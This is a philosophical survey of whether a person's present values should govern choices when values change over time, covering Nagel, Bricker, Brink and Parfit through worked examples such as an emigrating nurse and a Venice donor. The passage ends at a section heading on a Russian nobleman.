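# Do a Person's Present Values Have Authority When Values Change?

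## What it means for present values to have authority

People's values change over their lives, and some of their choices help change them. Philosophers disagree about how much weight a person making such a choice should give their present values compared with their past and future ones. "Values" here means whatever someone cares about for its own sake. The dispute arises in decision theory (the study of rational choice), theories of well-being, and ethics. It also extends beyond a single person's life, since choices made today may shape what later generations care about.

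A nurse is offered a hospital post in another country. She wants above all to live near her parents and brothers, and cares much less about independence. Most people in that country rank the two the other way round. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit the society they join. So the nurse can predict that after some years abroad she would put independence first and be glad she left. She should turn the post down if she judges by her present values, but take it if she judges by the values she would have after moving. She could know all the facts, including the salary and the climate, and still not know which values to judge them by. She can't rely on hindsight either, because if she stays, she will probably keep her present values and be glad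 of that choice too.

A person's present values have authority when they have the standing to settle some question. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from not specifying which question.

### Preference and expected utility

Decision theorists describe what people want in terms of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular agent ranks one thing above another. A utility function represents this ranking with numbers, giving a higher number to whatever the agent prefers. Economists once used "utility" to mean quantities of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure those. In modern usage, utility only represents preferences, so a high utility means that the agent wants something a great deal, whether or not getting it will make the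 agent happy.

When an agent is unsure how things will turn out, the standard method is to calculate each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a student has to choose between medicine and physics, and values both careers for their own sake. She gives life as a doctor a utility of 10, life as a physicist 6, and leaving university without a degree 0. She is certain she would finish physics but puts her chance of finishing medicine at 70 per cent.

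Expected utility of medicine = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Expected utility of physics = 1 × 6 = 6

So she should choose medicine. But that conclusion depends on the numbers she uses, and at forty she might use different ones.

### Changed beliefs and changed values

Before term starts, the student learns that half of applicants with her grades drop out of medicine. The expected utility of medicine falls to 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she now prefers physics. Yet she still ranks being a doctor above being a physicist, and she would switch back if the dropout figure proved wrong. Her preference between the two degrees was derived from a further preference and a belief about the facts.

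Now suppose that she never sees the dropout figure. She enrols in medicine, and in her first year a patient dies in front of her. She already knew that patients die and had a fair idea of how it would feel, so the death gives her no relevant information. Yet afterwards life as a doctor is worth only 5 to her, less than life as a physicist. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, tell a similar story about two medical students, only one of whom changes course. They call a preference fundamental if no other preference, together with the agent's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. If you keep asking people why they prefer one thing to another, you eventually reach something they just like more.

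In both histories, an onlooker sees the student give up medicine for physics. After reading the dropout figure, she has the same ends as before and merely knows more, which is an excellent reason to follow her later preference. She has no such reason after the patient's death, because nothing she learned shows that her earlier ranking was a mistake. The debate about authority concerns changes of this second kind.

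A change caused by information is not necessarily derived. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of an outgoing person who loses all interest in company after learning from a letter that a loved one has died. The news changes the person, but it does not make company a worse means to anything they wanted.

Some economists have doubted that fundamental preferences change at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that apparent changes of taste are changes in circumstances or information. On this approach, people who stopped wearing the shoulder pads of the 1980s had always wanted social distinction, and shoulder pads no longer provided it. If every case were like that, the nurse's problem would disappear, because her earlier and later selves would fundamentally want the same things. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a model with fixed tastes can usually be made to fit, but often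 only by adding assumptions as arbitrary as the ones it was meant to avoid. They also point out that heroin, growing up and pregnancy plausibly act on the nervous system, where preferences have their physical basis. That seems right, though Stigler and Becker's examples are still a useful warning against assuming that every change of behaviour is a change of values.

### Three kinds of authority

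A person's present values might determine what the person should do, what is good for the person, or which outcome is better. Writers often shift from one of these to another, which is risky because the answers can differ, as they may for the nurse. Perhaps she should stay, because staying serves what she cares about now. Moving could still be better for her if she would love her life abroad more than she loves her life at home. Which outcome is better overall also depends on other people. If her father falls ill, or the foreign hospital is desperately short of staff, the answer may change even if her own values and prospects stay the same.

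Strohmaier and Messerli quote the philosopher Isaacs, who holds that an agent should maximise expected utility using current beliefs and current utilities, even if this means preventing a later self from getting what it wants. One argument for this is that rational choice consists in taking means to one's ends, and nobody can be required to take means to ends they have not yet adopted. On this view, if the nurse now cares about being content in ten years' time, that concern counts because it is among her current values, but she need not also count her later wishes.

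McKerlie (2007) instead holds that when a choice will create one of two possible future selves with conflicting preferences, prudence requires creating the one with the higher well-being. This assumes we can tell which self that would be, which depends on what is good for a person. In its simplest form, as stated in Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the desire theory of well-being holds that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. If their wants change, the theory needs a further rule about which wants count.

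Giving authority to a person's later preferences does not always settle what they should choose. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't, so their later preference will favour whichever option they did not choose.

In Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, the problem is how to compare periods within one life. He takes a case from Thomas Nagel. A young man prefers his adventurous youth to the quiet old age he expects, and as an old man he prefers the quiet life. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, puts these numbers on it:

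| | Attitude to the adventurous youth | Attitude to the quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Held when young | 10 | −5 |
| Held when old | −3 | 7 |

Bykvist argues that a period is good for someone to the extent that they favour it while living through it. Only the 10 and the 7 matter, so youth was the better time. His main reason is that a period can hardly be good for a person at the time if they are indifferent to it while living through it. The rule also gives a stable answer. If the comparison between periods instead depended on the man's values at whatever age he made it, there would be no way to say whether his life had got better or worse.

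Moreno objects that Bykvist discards attitudes that may be real. If the young man truly minds that he will end up living quietly, she argues, that could make him worse off while he is young. She thinks two questions have been confused: how well off he is in each period, and how good each period is for him, given everything he ever feels about it. Adding along the rows answers the first (5 for youth, 4 for old age), and adding down the columns answers the second (7 and 2). She also explains why Bykvist's rule seems so natural. Someone who loves grapes and knows they will dislike them in old age does not usually mind that their older self will go without. When attitudes to other times carry no weight, as in this case, only the 10 and the 7 count. Bykvist and Moreno do disagree, but on either account the values the man holds when he makes a choice have no special authority over his good, and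 each of his values counts for the period in which he holds it.

The gap between what to do and what is good for a person is widest in a case that *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* takes from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A pill would replace his present attachments with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Suppose the new desires would be far better satisfied than his old ones. If well-being is desire satisfaction at the time, he would be better off taking the pill, yet most people would still refuse it. John Rawls complained that theories which recommend such trades turn people into "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for a higher total of satisfaction. A smaller version of the problem, which Yu (2022) calls the problem of prudential neutrality in *Hidden Desires*, arises even when the trade brings no gain. The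 desire theory apparently implies that, as far as self-interest goes, a person should be neutral between satisfying a desire they have and swapping it for an equally strong, satisfied one.

Arneson could defend refusing the pill in two ways. He could concede that taking it would make him better off but insist that his present attachments settle what he should do. Or he could deny that it would make him better off, perhaps because he can benefit only from the satisfaction of desires he already has. A person can accept either defence and reject the other.

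### Realism and subjectivism about value

Realists about value hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, so that a person's values can be mistaken even when they fit together perfectly. Subjectivists hold that things have value because people care about them, or would care about them under the right conditions.

If realism is true, the correct values have authority regardless of when someone holds them. A slaveholder who is coming to detest slavery should follow the new values, while an abolitionist who expects to grow comfortable with slavery should guard against the change. People have to judge which values are correct with the judgement they have at the time, so their present values still matter, but only as evidence, which better evidence can override.

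Realism may also supply fewer objective facts than the nurse or the student would need. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that there is an objective fact about whether studying business administration is more valuable than studying art. A realist about which outcomes are better also need not be a realist about what is good for a person. They could think it objectively true that the world goes better when people get what they want. Bykvist is sympathetic to a mixed view, on which a person's good depends partly on their attitudes and partly on whether their life has objective value.

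If no values are correct independently of what people care about, authority has to come from some standpoint that a person occupies or could occupy. This could be their present standpoint, a later one, that of their whole life, or the one they would have if they were better informed. Subjectivism, the view that value depends on what people care about, doesn't by itself give authority to the present standpoint, though subjectivists sometimes write as if it did. It takes a further argument to show that value depends on what a particular person cares about today.

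Bykvist doubts that conflicts between earlier and later selves can be resolved by appealing to idealised values, the ones an agent would hold with fuller information and clear thought. The two selves might agree if both were thinking well, but what someone would care about if fully informed still depends on their psychological make-up, which can also change. Defining ideal attitudes as those that track what is truly valuable would make them stable, but the attitudes would then no longer explain what is valuable, and the view would be a form of realism. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses a similar hope for humanity at large, that people will converge because they already agree on goods such as health and autonomy and because much of their moral disagreement is really about facts. Forethought is unconvinced that this agreement is grounds for optimism.

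### Value change and value drift

Discussions of changing values often use the phrase "value drift", but people disagree about what it covers. Marisa (2019) raised the problem in *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Some writers there used the phrase for any change in values, and others for a person's loss of altruistic motivation. Marisa thought that only the narrower sense described something almost certainly bad. LessWrong's *value drift* entry applies the phrase to both people and AI systems whose goals change over time, "often in ways that weren't originally intended". The *value change* entry from IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity, uses that more neutral term for everything from one person's change of heart to a shift between generations.

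A commenter named Larks answered Marisa by sorting changes by cause. A person may notice that two values conflict, think hard, and put one first. A blow to the head may alter someone's personality. Years of propaganda may wear a person down, or someone may adopt an opinion because they have sensed, without admitting it, that it carries status. Larks suspected, without data, that the thoughtful kind is rare and that most apparent examples are really propaganda or status-seeking. The sorting is still useful because it suggests using "value change" for any change in fundamental preferences and "value drift" for value change that the person's own reflection does not guide.

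By that definition, the change in the nurse's values may or may not be drift. If she comes to prize independence simply because everyone around her does, her values have drifted, even though she foresaw this when she accepted the post. If she notices the pull, thinks about what independence has given her and what her family has lost by it, and decides in its favour, her values have changed without drifting. Drift need not be a change for the worse, since people can pick up kindness from kind colleagues without thinking about it.

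## 1970 to 1980: giving weight to the values of a whole life

A person could give weight to the values of their whole life instead of letting their present values decide. Thomas Nagel gave an influential argument for doing so in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), and a decade later a second philosopher worked out how it might be done.

### Nagel's timeless reasons

Nagel argued against the view, usually traced to David Hume, that people have reason to do only what serves their present desires. Someone who will spend July in Italy will want to speak Italian there, but in January has no desire that Italian lessons would serve. On the Humean view, this traveller has no reason to take lessons in January, even though they know they will want to speak Italian in July.

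Nagel's alternative starts from his formula for a reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* quotes. A reason is a description such that, if it is true of an event, a person has some reason to promote that event. The formula contains no date, so if speaking Italian in July fits such a description, the traveller has a reason to promote it and can act on that reason in January by enrolling in a class. *Nagel's Internalism* uses the same example to show how one timeless reason supports a series of acts, from signing up for the beginners' course to speaking fluently on arrival. Nagel accepted that a desire lies behind every action, but he thought the reason could come first and justify the desire.

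MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, lists the absurdities that Nagel found in the Humean view. On this view, people can have reason to prepare for something they know they will have reason not to do, or no reason to prepare for something they know they will want. They can also have reason to do today what they will have reason to undo tomorrow. Nagel thought that anyone who accepts this treats their future self as less real than their present one. He also imagined someone who now wants to become a policeman at thirty-five, but does not expect the desire to last or any other reason for joining the police to arise. Nagel thought it would be very odd to act on such a desire, which he compared to a nervous symptom.

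Humeans can't dismiss all present desires for future things, because they use such desires to explain prudence. On their view, people save for old age because they now want to be comfortable then. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon*, named after Nagel's example of a passing desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow, argues that the Humean view can account for both prudent saving and odd desires like this one.

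MacIntosh defends Hume differently, arguing that a rational person's earlier and later values seldom conflict in the way Nagel feared. People are usually more likely to get what they want if they go on wanting it, so their present values give them reason to keep those values. The exceptions are cases where dropping a value serves it. In MacIntosh's example, a man who wants to be attractive to women should lose that desire if men who have it look unattractive. A rational person's later values will therefore mostly be the earlier ones, or replacements that the earlier ones gave reason to adopt. By this rule, the nurse from the previous section, whose wish to live near her family would weaken if she moved abroad, has reason to avoid the move. But the rule makes her earlier values determine which later ones are admissible, and she wants to know whether they have that authority.

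According to *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, most philosophers agree that a person in agony has a reason to try to stop it, but they disagree about whether someone who foresees being in agony must already have a reason to prevent it.

### Expecting to hold values one now rejects

Nagel saw no difficulty when a person is indifferent to the change itself. Someone who expects to prefer mountains to beaches by age fifty can plan future holidays accordingly. In a passage that Brink (2010) quotes in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Nagel turned to the harder case of a person who expects to adopt principles they now find pernicious, and to come to find their present principles pernicious.

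A pacifist may expect to become a militarist. On Nagel's account, prudence requires him to promote whatever there will be reason to do. But the pacifist expects only that he will *believe* there is reason to support wars, and he thinks that belief will be false. By contrast, nobody doubts that the traveller's future wish to speak Italian will give her a reason. Nagel was not sure that the pacifist's present beliefs gave him any grounds for judging what he would have reason to do later. If they did not, Nagel said, the requirement of prudence might not apply.

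Bruckner's *Silent prudence* later argued that prudence does not apply to some choices between present and future. On this view, just as morality neither requires nor forbids tying the right shoe before the left, prudence neither requires nor forbids any option in these choices, so every option is permissible. If the pacifist's choice is one of them, he makes no prudential mistake whether he gives his savings to the peace movement or keeps them for the cause he expects to join. This is an uncomfortable conclusion about such a weighty choice, but it may be correct, since a choice can matter enormously without there being a best option for the person making it.

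Bruckner thinks that principles can settle some conflicts between a person's present and later preferences. In *Prudence and justice*, Bruckner proposes basing these principles on a hypothetical agreement, much as some philosophers base principles of justice on an agreement between people with rival claims.

### Bricker's tree of lives

In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker tried to specify exactly how a person's wants at different times should combine. He counts an act as prudent if it would turn out best for the agent by the agent's own standards, whether or not anyone could know this in advance. He leaves open whether it is rational to be prudent, so his theory is about what makes a life go well for the person living it and does not settle what that person should do.

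But a person's own standards can change. Bricker imagines a man who achieves everything he set out to do in his youth and then, as an old man, looks back on it with disgust. It would be one-sided to call the life prudent because the young man approved of it, or imprudent because the old man does not. The life would have been more prudent if it had satisfied both, and less so if it had satisfied neither.

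The theory first lays out a person's possible lives as a tree. Each moment when the person could act in more than one way is a fork, and each path from birth to the tip of a branch is a complete life. At every moment along every branch, the person living that life has preferences among all the complete lives on the tree. Bricker represents these preferences with numbers because he needs to know how strong each one is as well as how long it lasts. He admits that nobody has preferences this precise.

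He then combines the numbers from the different times of one life into a single timeless ranking by averaging them:

Timeless utility of a life = sum of the utilities the person gives it at each time ÷ length of the person's life

Bricker explains why he averages by describing a man of fifty with incurable cancer, who can end his life now or live through one more year of mental and physical decline. The man has always thought such a year worthless. Each year he gives the longer life 100 and the shorter one 101. If Bricker added the yearly figures, the longer life would total 5,100 (51 × 100) and the shorter one 5,050 (50 × 101), so the longer life would come out ahead because the extra year adds another 100 points. The averages are 100 and 101, which favor the shorter life, as the man always has.

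### Comparing lives with different rankings

Averaging resolves conflicts between the values of earlier and later selves within one life. But a present choice can determine which later selves there will be, so different branches of the tree may produce different timeless rankings. An agent then can't just follow their timeless ranking, because which ranking they have depends partly on what they choose.

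Bricker first considers calling a life ideally prudent if the person living it ranks it above every alternative. He rejects this definition by imagining a pill that makes whoever takes it the miserable slave of a wicked master, but also makes them prefer whatever actually happens to anything that might have happened. The slave's life is bad by his own timeless ranking, but every other life is worse, so taking the pill would count as ideally prudent under this definition.

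So Bricker scores each life by the timeless ranking of the person who would live it, and recommends the life with the highest score. The slave's life scores below zero and the life without the pill scores above it. He applies the same rule to a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is in rural Wyoming, and who would otherwise drive a taxi in New York. The man now dislikes the country, and would go on disliking it in New York. If he moved, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and would be far more satisfied than the taxi driver. Bricker gives no figures, but these fit his description:

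| | Life in Wyoming | Life in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless ranking of the man who moves | 60 | 20 |
| Timeless ranking of the man who stays | 5 | 30 |

Each man prefers his own life, so both choices would have passed the first test. Under Bricker's rule, comparing the 60 with the 30 favors Wyoming, regardless of what the taxi driver would think of it.

The rule requires a common scale for the satisfaction of two people who will never both exist. Bricker replies that averaging over a lifetime already requires comparisons between different times, and that a person can vary as much within one life as between two possible lives. That seems fair, but it won't reassure readers who already doubted that a student's enthusiasms and a pensioner's contentment could be measured on the same scale.

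On this theory, the nurse's present values count in proportion to how strongly and how long she holds them, and get no extra weight for being present. If she emigrates at thirty and lives to eighty, thirty years of wanting to be near her family go into the average. The more strongly she wanted this, the better her life abroad has to be to outweigh those years.

### Conditional desires

Some clashes between earlier and later selves are only apparent. Bricker describes ordering a huge dinner and wanting dessert afterwards, when he will be too full to want it. His preferences range over complete lives, which include what he will want at the end of the meal, and he does not prefer a life in which he is served a dessert he no longer wants. His desire for dessert was conditional on his still wanting it when it arrived, so once his appetite has gone there is no conflict to weigh. Bricker credits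 the distinction to an unpublished 1977 manuscript by Derek Parfit.

Other desires are not conditional in this way. A writer devotes his whole life to producing a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. He finishes it just as a deadly disease strikes, and his last act must be either to send the manuscript to a publisher or to leave it where nobody will find it. He calmly decides that he cares nothing for posthumous fame and would rather not publish. If someone had asked him in his youth whether his altered later self should make this decision, he would probably have answered "definitely not!" His earlier desire for fame did not depend on his continuing to want it, so it really does conflict with his present wish not to publish.

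Bricker's theory averages preferences over a lifetime, so the writer's earlier preferences count. Decades of ambition will normally outweigh a few hours of indifference, and he should publish. Bricker mentions another conception of prudence, which counts only present and future preferences. Under that conception, the writer should not publish. Parfit later argued directly against neutrality about past desires.

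Bricker asks what the earlier self would have said about a change of mind. This test gives a clear result for dessert and for the masterpiece, but a less clear one for the nurse, who may never have asked herself whether she wants to live near her parents even if she stops caring about it.

### Making oneself want what one will get

If prudence consists in fitting one's life to one's preferences, people can achieve it by changing the world to suit their preferences or by changing their preferences to suit the world. Bricker endorses both. The second option becomes alarming in his example of a complacency pill, which makes whoever takes it completely satisfied with their circumstances, whatever happens. It resembles the pill in Arneson's example, which replaces a person's attachments with desires that are easier to satisfy.

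Averaging offers some protection, because the disgust a person felt before taking the pill still counts. Suppose a woman will live to eighty and would rate her life without the pill at 40 every year. She rates the life with the pill at −50 in each year before she takes it and 100 in each year after.

Pill at seventy: (70 × −50 + 10 × 100) ÷ 80 ≈ −31

Pill at twenty: (20 × −50 + 60 × 100) ÷ 80 = 62.5

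So under Bricker's rule, she should refuse the pill at seventy but take it at twenty, because she would then be complacent for most of her life.

As a way out, Bricker considers ranking lives by what all the person's possible selves think of them, since most would presumably find artificial complacency contemptible. He rejects this because those selves include one for every mistake the person could have made. He calls them "a pretty shabby lot" and sees no reason to care about their opinions. He prefers to say that a sharp enough break in someone's preferences amounts to death. He doubts that the complacent person would be him, which would make taking the pill a kind of suicide. He adds that survival may be a matter of degree, and that a full theory would have to allow for this.

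Bricker's reply is not very convincing. Brink, writing about a related argument of Parfit's, points out that self-improvement can transform a person just as thoroughly, as when a neo-Nazi replaces hatred with tolerance. If sweeping change counted as death, the neo-Nazi would have less prudential reason to reform. Brink thinks psychological connections can survive a great change of character if the person plays a suitable part in bringing it about. Bricker's reply also seems to depend on how quickly the pill works. A drug that produced the same complacency over twenty years would involve no sharp break, but it would hardly be more attractive.

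The philosopher Dale Dorsey objects to treating the two routes to satisfaction as equal. He argues that engineering one's desires is not the same success as achieving what one already wanted. Suppose two sisters each want to build a boat. One builds it. The other gives up and has a hypnotist make her want exactly what she already has, a half-finished hull in the garage. Bricker can say that the second sister's unsatisfied earlier desire lowers her average, but the loss is small if she visits the hypnotist early enough. Even if the two averages were equal, only one sister would have done what she set out to do.

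The objection shouldn't apply to every desire people deliberately cultivate. A runner who loses a leg and teaches herself to love sailing has not cheated. She still has to learn to sail, whereas the hypnotised sister picked a desire she could satisfy without doing anything more.

### Brink's defence of temporal neutrality

Brink defends temporal neutrality, the principle behind both Nagel's argument and Bricker's averaging. It holds that the time at which something happens in a life does not in itself affect how much it should count. Timing can still matter indirectly. For instance, if a life that improves is better than one that declines, a temporally neutral person has reason to put the good things later.

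His main argument concerns compensation. Someone who endures the dentist today to avoid toothache next year benefits from the sacrifice, but someone who suffers for another person's good is not compensated unless the other returns the favour. This explains why people might owe equal concern to all the times of their own lives without owing it to everyone else's, a combination that Nagel and Parfit both found unstable.

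A critic could reply that the person in the dentist's chair and the later person without toothache are different parts of a life, so the first part is not compensated for its sacrifice. Brink answers that a momentary part of a person does not last long enough to act or to be compensated. Longer parts overlap, so any moment belongs to indefinitely many of them, and we cannot tell which one is owed compensation. He concludes that the agent who makes the sacrifice is the whole person.

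This argument is harder to apply when ideals change, because a later self with different ideals may not see the results of an earlier sacrifice as a benefit. Brink first responds that many such conflicts are avoidable. A young socialist probably isn't bound to become a complacent bourgeois, and if his present ideals are worthwhile, he can make choices that preserve them.

When a conflict is unavoidable, Brink asks how good the two sets of ideals are. If the later ones are better, the person has reason to act on them, even without yet seeing why. If both are worthless, the person should find a third set. If both are valuable, the person should moderate the present pursuit enough to leave room for substantial success at both. For example, an athlete may find that a career in professional sport would leave her without the education and health she will need for what she cares about later. If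 no compromise is possible, she can settle for modest success at each, or she can choose one by a method that gives both an equal chance, such as tossing a coin, and pursue it wholeheartedly. Brink finds neither option attractive, but he thinks such dilemmas are rare.

All of this assumes realism about value, which Bricker's theory was designed to do without. Realism gives Nagel's pacifist an answer of sorts, which is to follow whichever ideal is in fact better. A subjectivist can't sort the cases by which ideal is in fact better.

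For the nurse, both ideals are worthwhile and the conflict is avoidable. Brink's first response allows her to stay at home and keep her present values, while under Bricker's rule she should go abroad if she would be more satisfied there over her whole life. Temporal neutrality doesn't settle which view is right, because equal concern for every part of a life doesn't determine which of two lives she should lead.

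## 1984: Parfit's defence of acting on present values

Nagel and Bricker gave a person's present values no extra weight for being present. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that present values have special authority over what a person should do. He was attacking the common belief that it is irrational for people to do what they know will be worse for them.

### The self-interest theory and the present-aim theory

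According to the self-interest theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would make their own life go as well as possible. The theory allows different accounts of what makes a life go well, which might be happiness, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as knowledge and liberty. On any of these accounts, the theory requires temporal neutrality.

According to the present-aim theory, a person's reasons depend on what they want or value when they act. Parfit describes three versions. The instrumental version is the Humean view that Nagel attacked, on which people have most reason to do what would best fulfil their present desires. The deliberative version replaces these with the desires they would now have if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. The critical version, which Parfit prefers, adds that desires can be irrational. A desire for something that is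 in no way worth wanting gives no reason to act. People may also be rationally required to want certain things, in which case they have reason to pursue those things even if they don't want them. The critical version can also exclude desires that people wish they did not have, and include their ideals and moral beliefs.

Parfit illustrates irrational desires with a man who cares about his pains as other people do, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, though he knows he will mind the agony when it comes. He has no false beliefs, so his choice isn't irrational according to the instrumental version. Nor is it irrational according to the deliberative version if he would still be indifferent after thinking clearly. According to the critical version, it is irrational because the day of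 the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain.

The present-aim theory gives people who now care about their future a reason to protect it, though it is easily mistaken for advice to live for the moment. Suppose that someone in agony can either wait one more minute, after which the pain will stop for ever, or press a button that stops it at once but brings it back a few minutes later for fifty years. A person who cared only about their present state of mind would press the button. The present-aim theory doesn't recommend this to anyone who now wants to avoid fifty years of agony. The critical version may even require people to care equally about every part of their future, but it allows them to care more about something other than their own future.

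In another of Parfit's examples, a man chooses a painful death to save several other people. He knows that if he let them die, he would feel no remorse and the rest of his life would be well worth living. The self-interest theory implies that his choice is irrational. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell finds no fair basis for that verdict and reports that philosophers now overwhelmingly reject the theory.

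### Neutral about time but partial about persons

Parfit also argues that the self-interest theory is unstable because it treats "I" and "now" differently. Someone who holds it may ask why they should give up their own happiness for another person's, but not why they should give up what they want now for what they will want later. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had put these two challenges side by side. Parfit points out that every choice is made by a particular person at a particular time. If a reason can hold for one person and not for another, it could also hold for a person at one time and not at another. Anyone who rejects both kinds of partiality is left with an impartial morality, and anyone who accepts both is left with the present-aim theory, while the self-interest theory accepts partiality towards oneself but not towards the present.

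This position is difficult to defend against an imaginary man, Proximus, who cares more about the near future just because it is near. He puts off pains even when he knows this will make them worse. The obvious objection is that a pain hurts just as much when it is further off. Parfit thinks this is an excellent argument, but a self-interest theorist can't use it, because a pain also hurts just as much when it is someone else's. A defender of the critical version can still call Proximus irrational, because that version can require people to care equally about all of their own future.

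Parfit admits that the analogy between "I" and "now" is only formal. He also grants some force to the reply that every later time will one day be "now" for a person, whereas other people will never be "me". Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, argues that the answer depends on what an agent is. If agents existed only for a moment, their reasons would come from that moment's concerns. But people persist over time, and their later concerns are as much their own as their present ones. Brink's argument that the whole person both makes a sacrifice and receives the compensation supports the same view. The self-interest theorist can therefore offer a reason why persons matter more than times. Parfit allows that his arguments might prove only that it is rational to follow either theory when they conflict, though he believes they prove more.

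### Desires that a person has lost for good

Temporal neutrality is awkward for anyone who also thinks that people benefit from getting what they want. If it makes no difference when a person has a desire, past desires should count as much as present ones. Like Bricker, Parfit sets aside conditional desires, which a person wants fulfilled only if they still have them. But suppose he meets a stranger on a train who tells him her life's ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that he will soon stop caring. His desire is not conditional, because he wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares.

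He then imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying regularly into a preservation fund. His two strongest desires are that Venice should survive and that he should be one of its saviours, and he wants both even if he later stops caring. Then a new passion takes over, and he stops caring about Venice for good. He has only a few years to live, so if a desire's strength and duration both count, his fifty years of devotion may outweigh everything he will want from now on. On the self-interest theory, it would then be irrational for him to stop paying into the fund.

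The same problem arises in Parfit's own life. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, he wanted above all to be a poet, even if other careers later tempted him. He lost this desire without coming to think poetry less worthwhile. If his past desires count equally, he has a strong reason to write poems now, which most people would find hard to believe. Self-interest theorists could instead give past desires no weight, but then they would be treating the timing of a desire as relevant, and would have to explain why future desires count fully while past ones don't count at all.

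These examples show more about what people should do than about what is good for them. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, Sarch (2013) suggests that people favour their present selves partly because they experience them far more vividly than they remember their childhood selves. That explains why they care less about what they used to want, but it does not show that ignoring those desires makes their lives better overall. In *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, Bruckner argues that satisfying a past desire now makes the person better off in the past. If so, another payment to the Venice fund could make the donor's earlier decades better for him, but he could accept this and still deny that he has any reason to pay.

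### Desires that rest on value judgements

A self-interest theorist might reply that the donor must have changed his mind about whether Venice is worth saving, and that people can ignore past desires based on judgements they now reject. Parfit finds this plausible for most such desires, but not for the poet's, since the poet had not changed any such judgement. But he points out that the same reasoning would let people ignore future desires based on judgements they now reject.

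Parfit borrows an example from Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If the self-interest theory is true, he should give both sets of values equal weight. He would have to avoid signing political petitions that might seriously embarrass his conservative middle-aged self, unless signing did enough to fulfil his other desires. He could discount his later values because he might never hold them, but not because he thinks them worthless. Parfit calls weighing values this way clearly irrational, and perhaps logically impossible.

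Someone who judges that a thing is worth wanting has to think that the opposite judgement is wrong. Tastes are different, since someone who expects to come to prefer mountains to beaches need not think that either preference is mistaken. Parfit compares judgements about what is worth wanting with beliefs. A person can say that something is true although they used to doubt it and may doubt it again, but they can't sincerely say so without now believing it. Similarly, people who want to act on the best values can only act on the ones that now seem best to them.

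The argument therefore implies that Nagel's pacifist, who expects to become a militarist, should act on his pacifism. This is a claim about what is rational given his beliefs, which may be false. It can be rational to drink wine that, unknown to the drinker, contains poison. The argument also does not settle which life would be better for the young man in Nagel's example.

People sometimes expect their judgement to improve. Parfit replies that anyone who can already predict a particular change of mind, and thinks the later view will be better justified, has in effect changed their mind already. This doesn't cover people who expect to be wiser at fifty but have no idea what they will then think. They can't adopt the wiser view yet, but they can keep their options open. The present-aim theory allows this if they now want wiser judgement to guide them. People who expect their judgement to get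 worse have reason to guard against the change. Parfit remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected work.

### Why the present should count for more than the past

If the Venice donor can dismiss his earlier devotion as something he has outgrown, his future self can dismiss his new passion in the same way. Parfit accepts this. On the present-aim theory, it can be rational to do today what it will be rational to undo tomorrow, and even to lay traps for one's future self. Nagel had objected to this implication, but Parfit answers that there is no contradiction, because the reasons belong to the same person at different times.

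But acting on present values can achieve less of what a person values at each time. Suppose a woman cares most about a choir at thirty and about a public garden at sixty, and neither desire is conditional on her continuing to have it. At thirty, she can do 2 units of good for the choir or save money that will do 3 for the garden. At sixty, she can do 2 for the garden or 3 for the choir. If she acts on her present values both times, the choir and the garden each get 2 units of good instead of 3.

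| | Good done for the choir | Good done for the garden |
|---|---|---|
| She acts on her present desire at both ages | 2 | 2 |
| She serves her other desire at both ages | 3 | 3 |

By always acting on her present desire, the woman does worse by both her earlier and her later desires. Parfit would reply that at each age she did the best she could for what she wanted then, which is all the present-aim theory asks of her. He adds that people who all follow the self-interest theory can also do worse, in self-interested terms, than people who all follow morality. If self-interest theorists don't think this refutes their own theory, they can't use the woman's case to refute the present-aim theory.

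The reply is consistent, but the woman may still wonder why she should trust what she values now. Someone who has abandoned their convictions at twenty, thirty and forty has evidence that they will abandon the next ones too. Parfit concedes that it may be arrogant to assume one is more likely to be right now than at other times, but it may be just as arrogant to assume one is more likely to be right than other people. So the doubt supports giving weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right, which goes well beyond the self-interest theory. Parfit is drawn to both the reply and the doubt.

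A better reason to treat past and future values differently is that people often know why they gave up an earlier conviction and can check whether the reason was good. When they expect to give up a present conviction, they usually have only a forecast, with no argument to examine. This helps the former militarist, who was persuaded by the case for peace, justify setting aside his old values, but it does not help the former poet, whose desire faded without any reason. The poet's present desires are no better than his old one and have authority only because he has them now, when he must act.

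### The Russian nobleman

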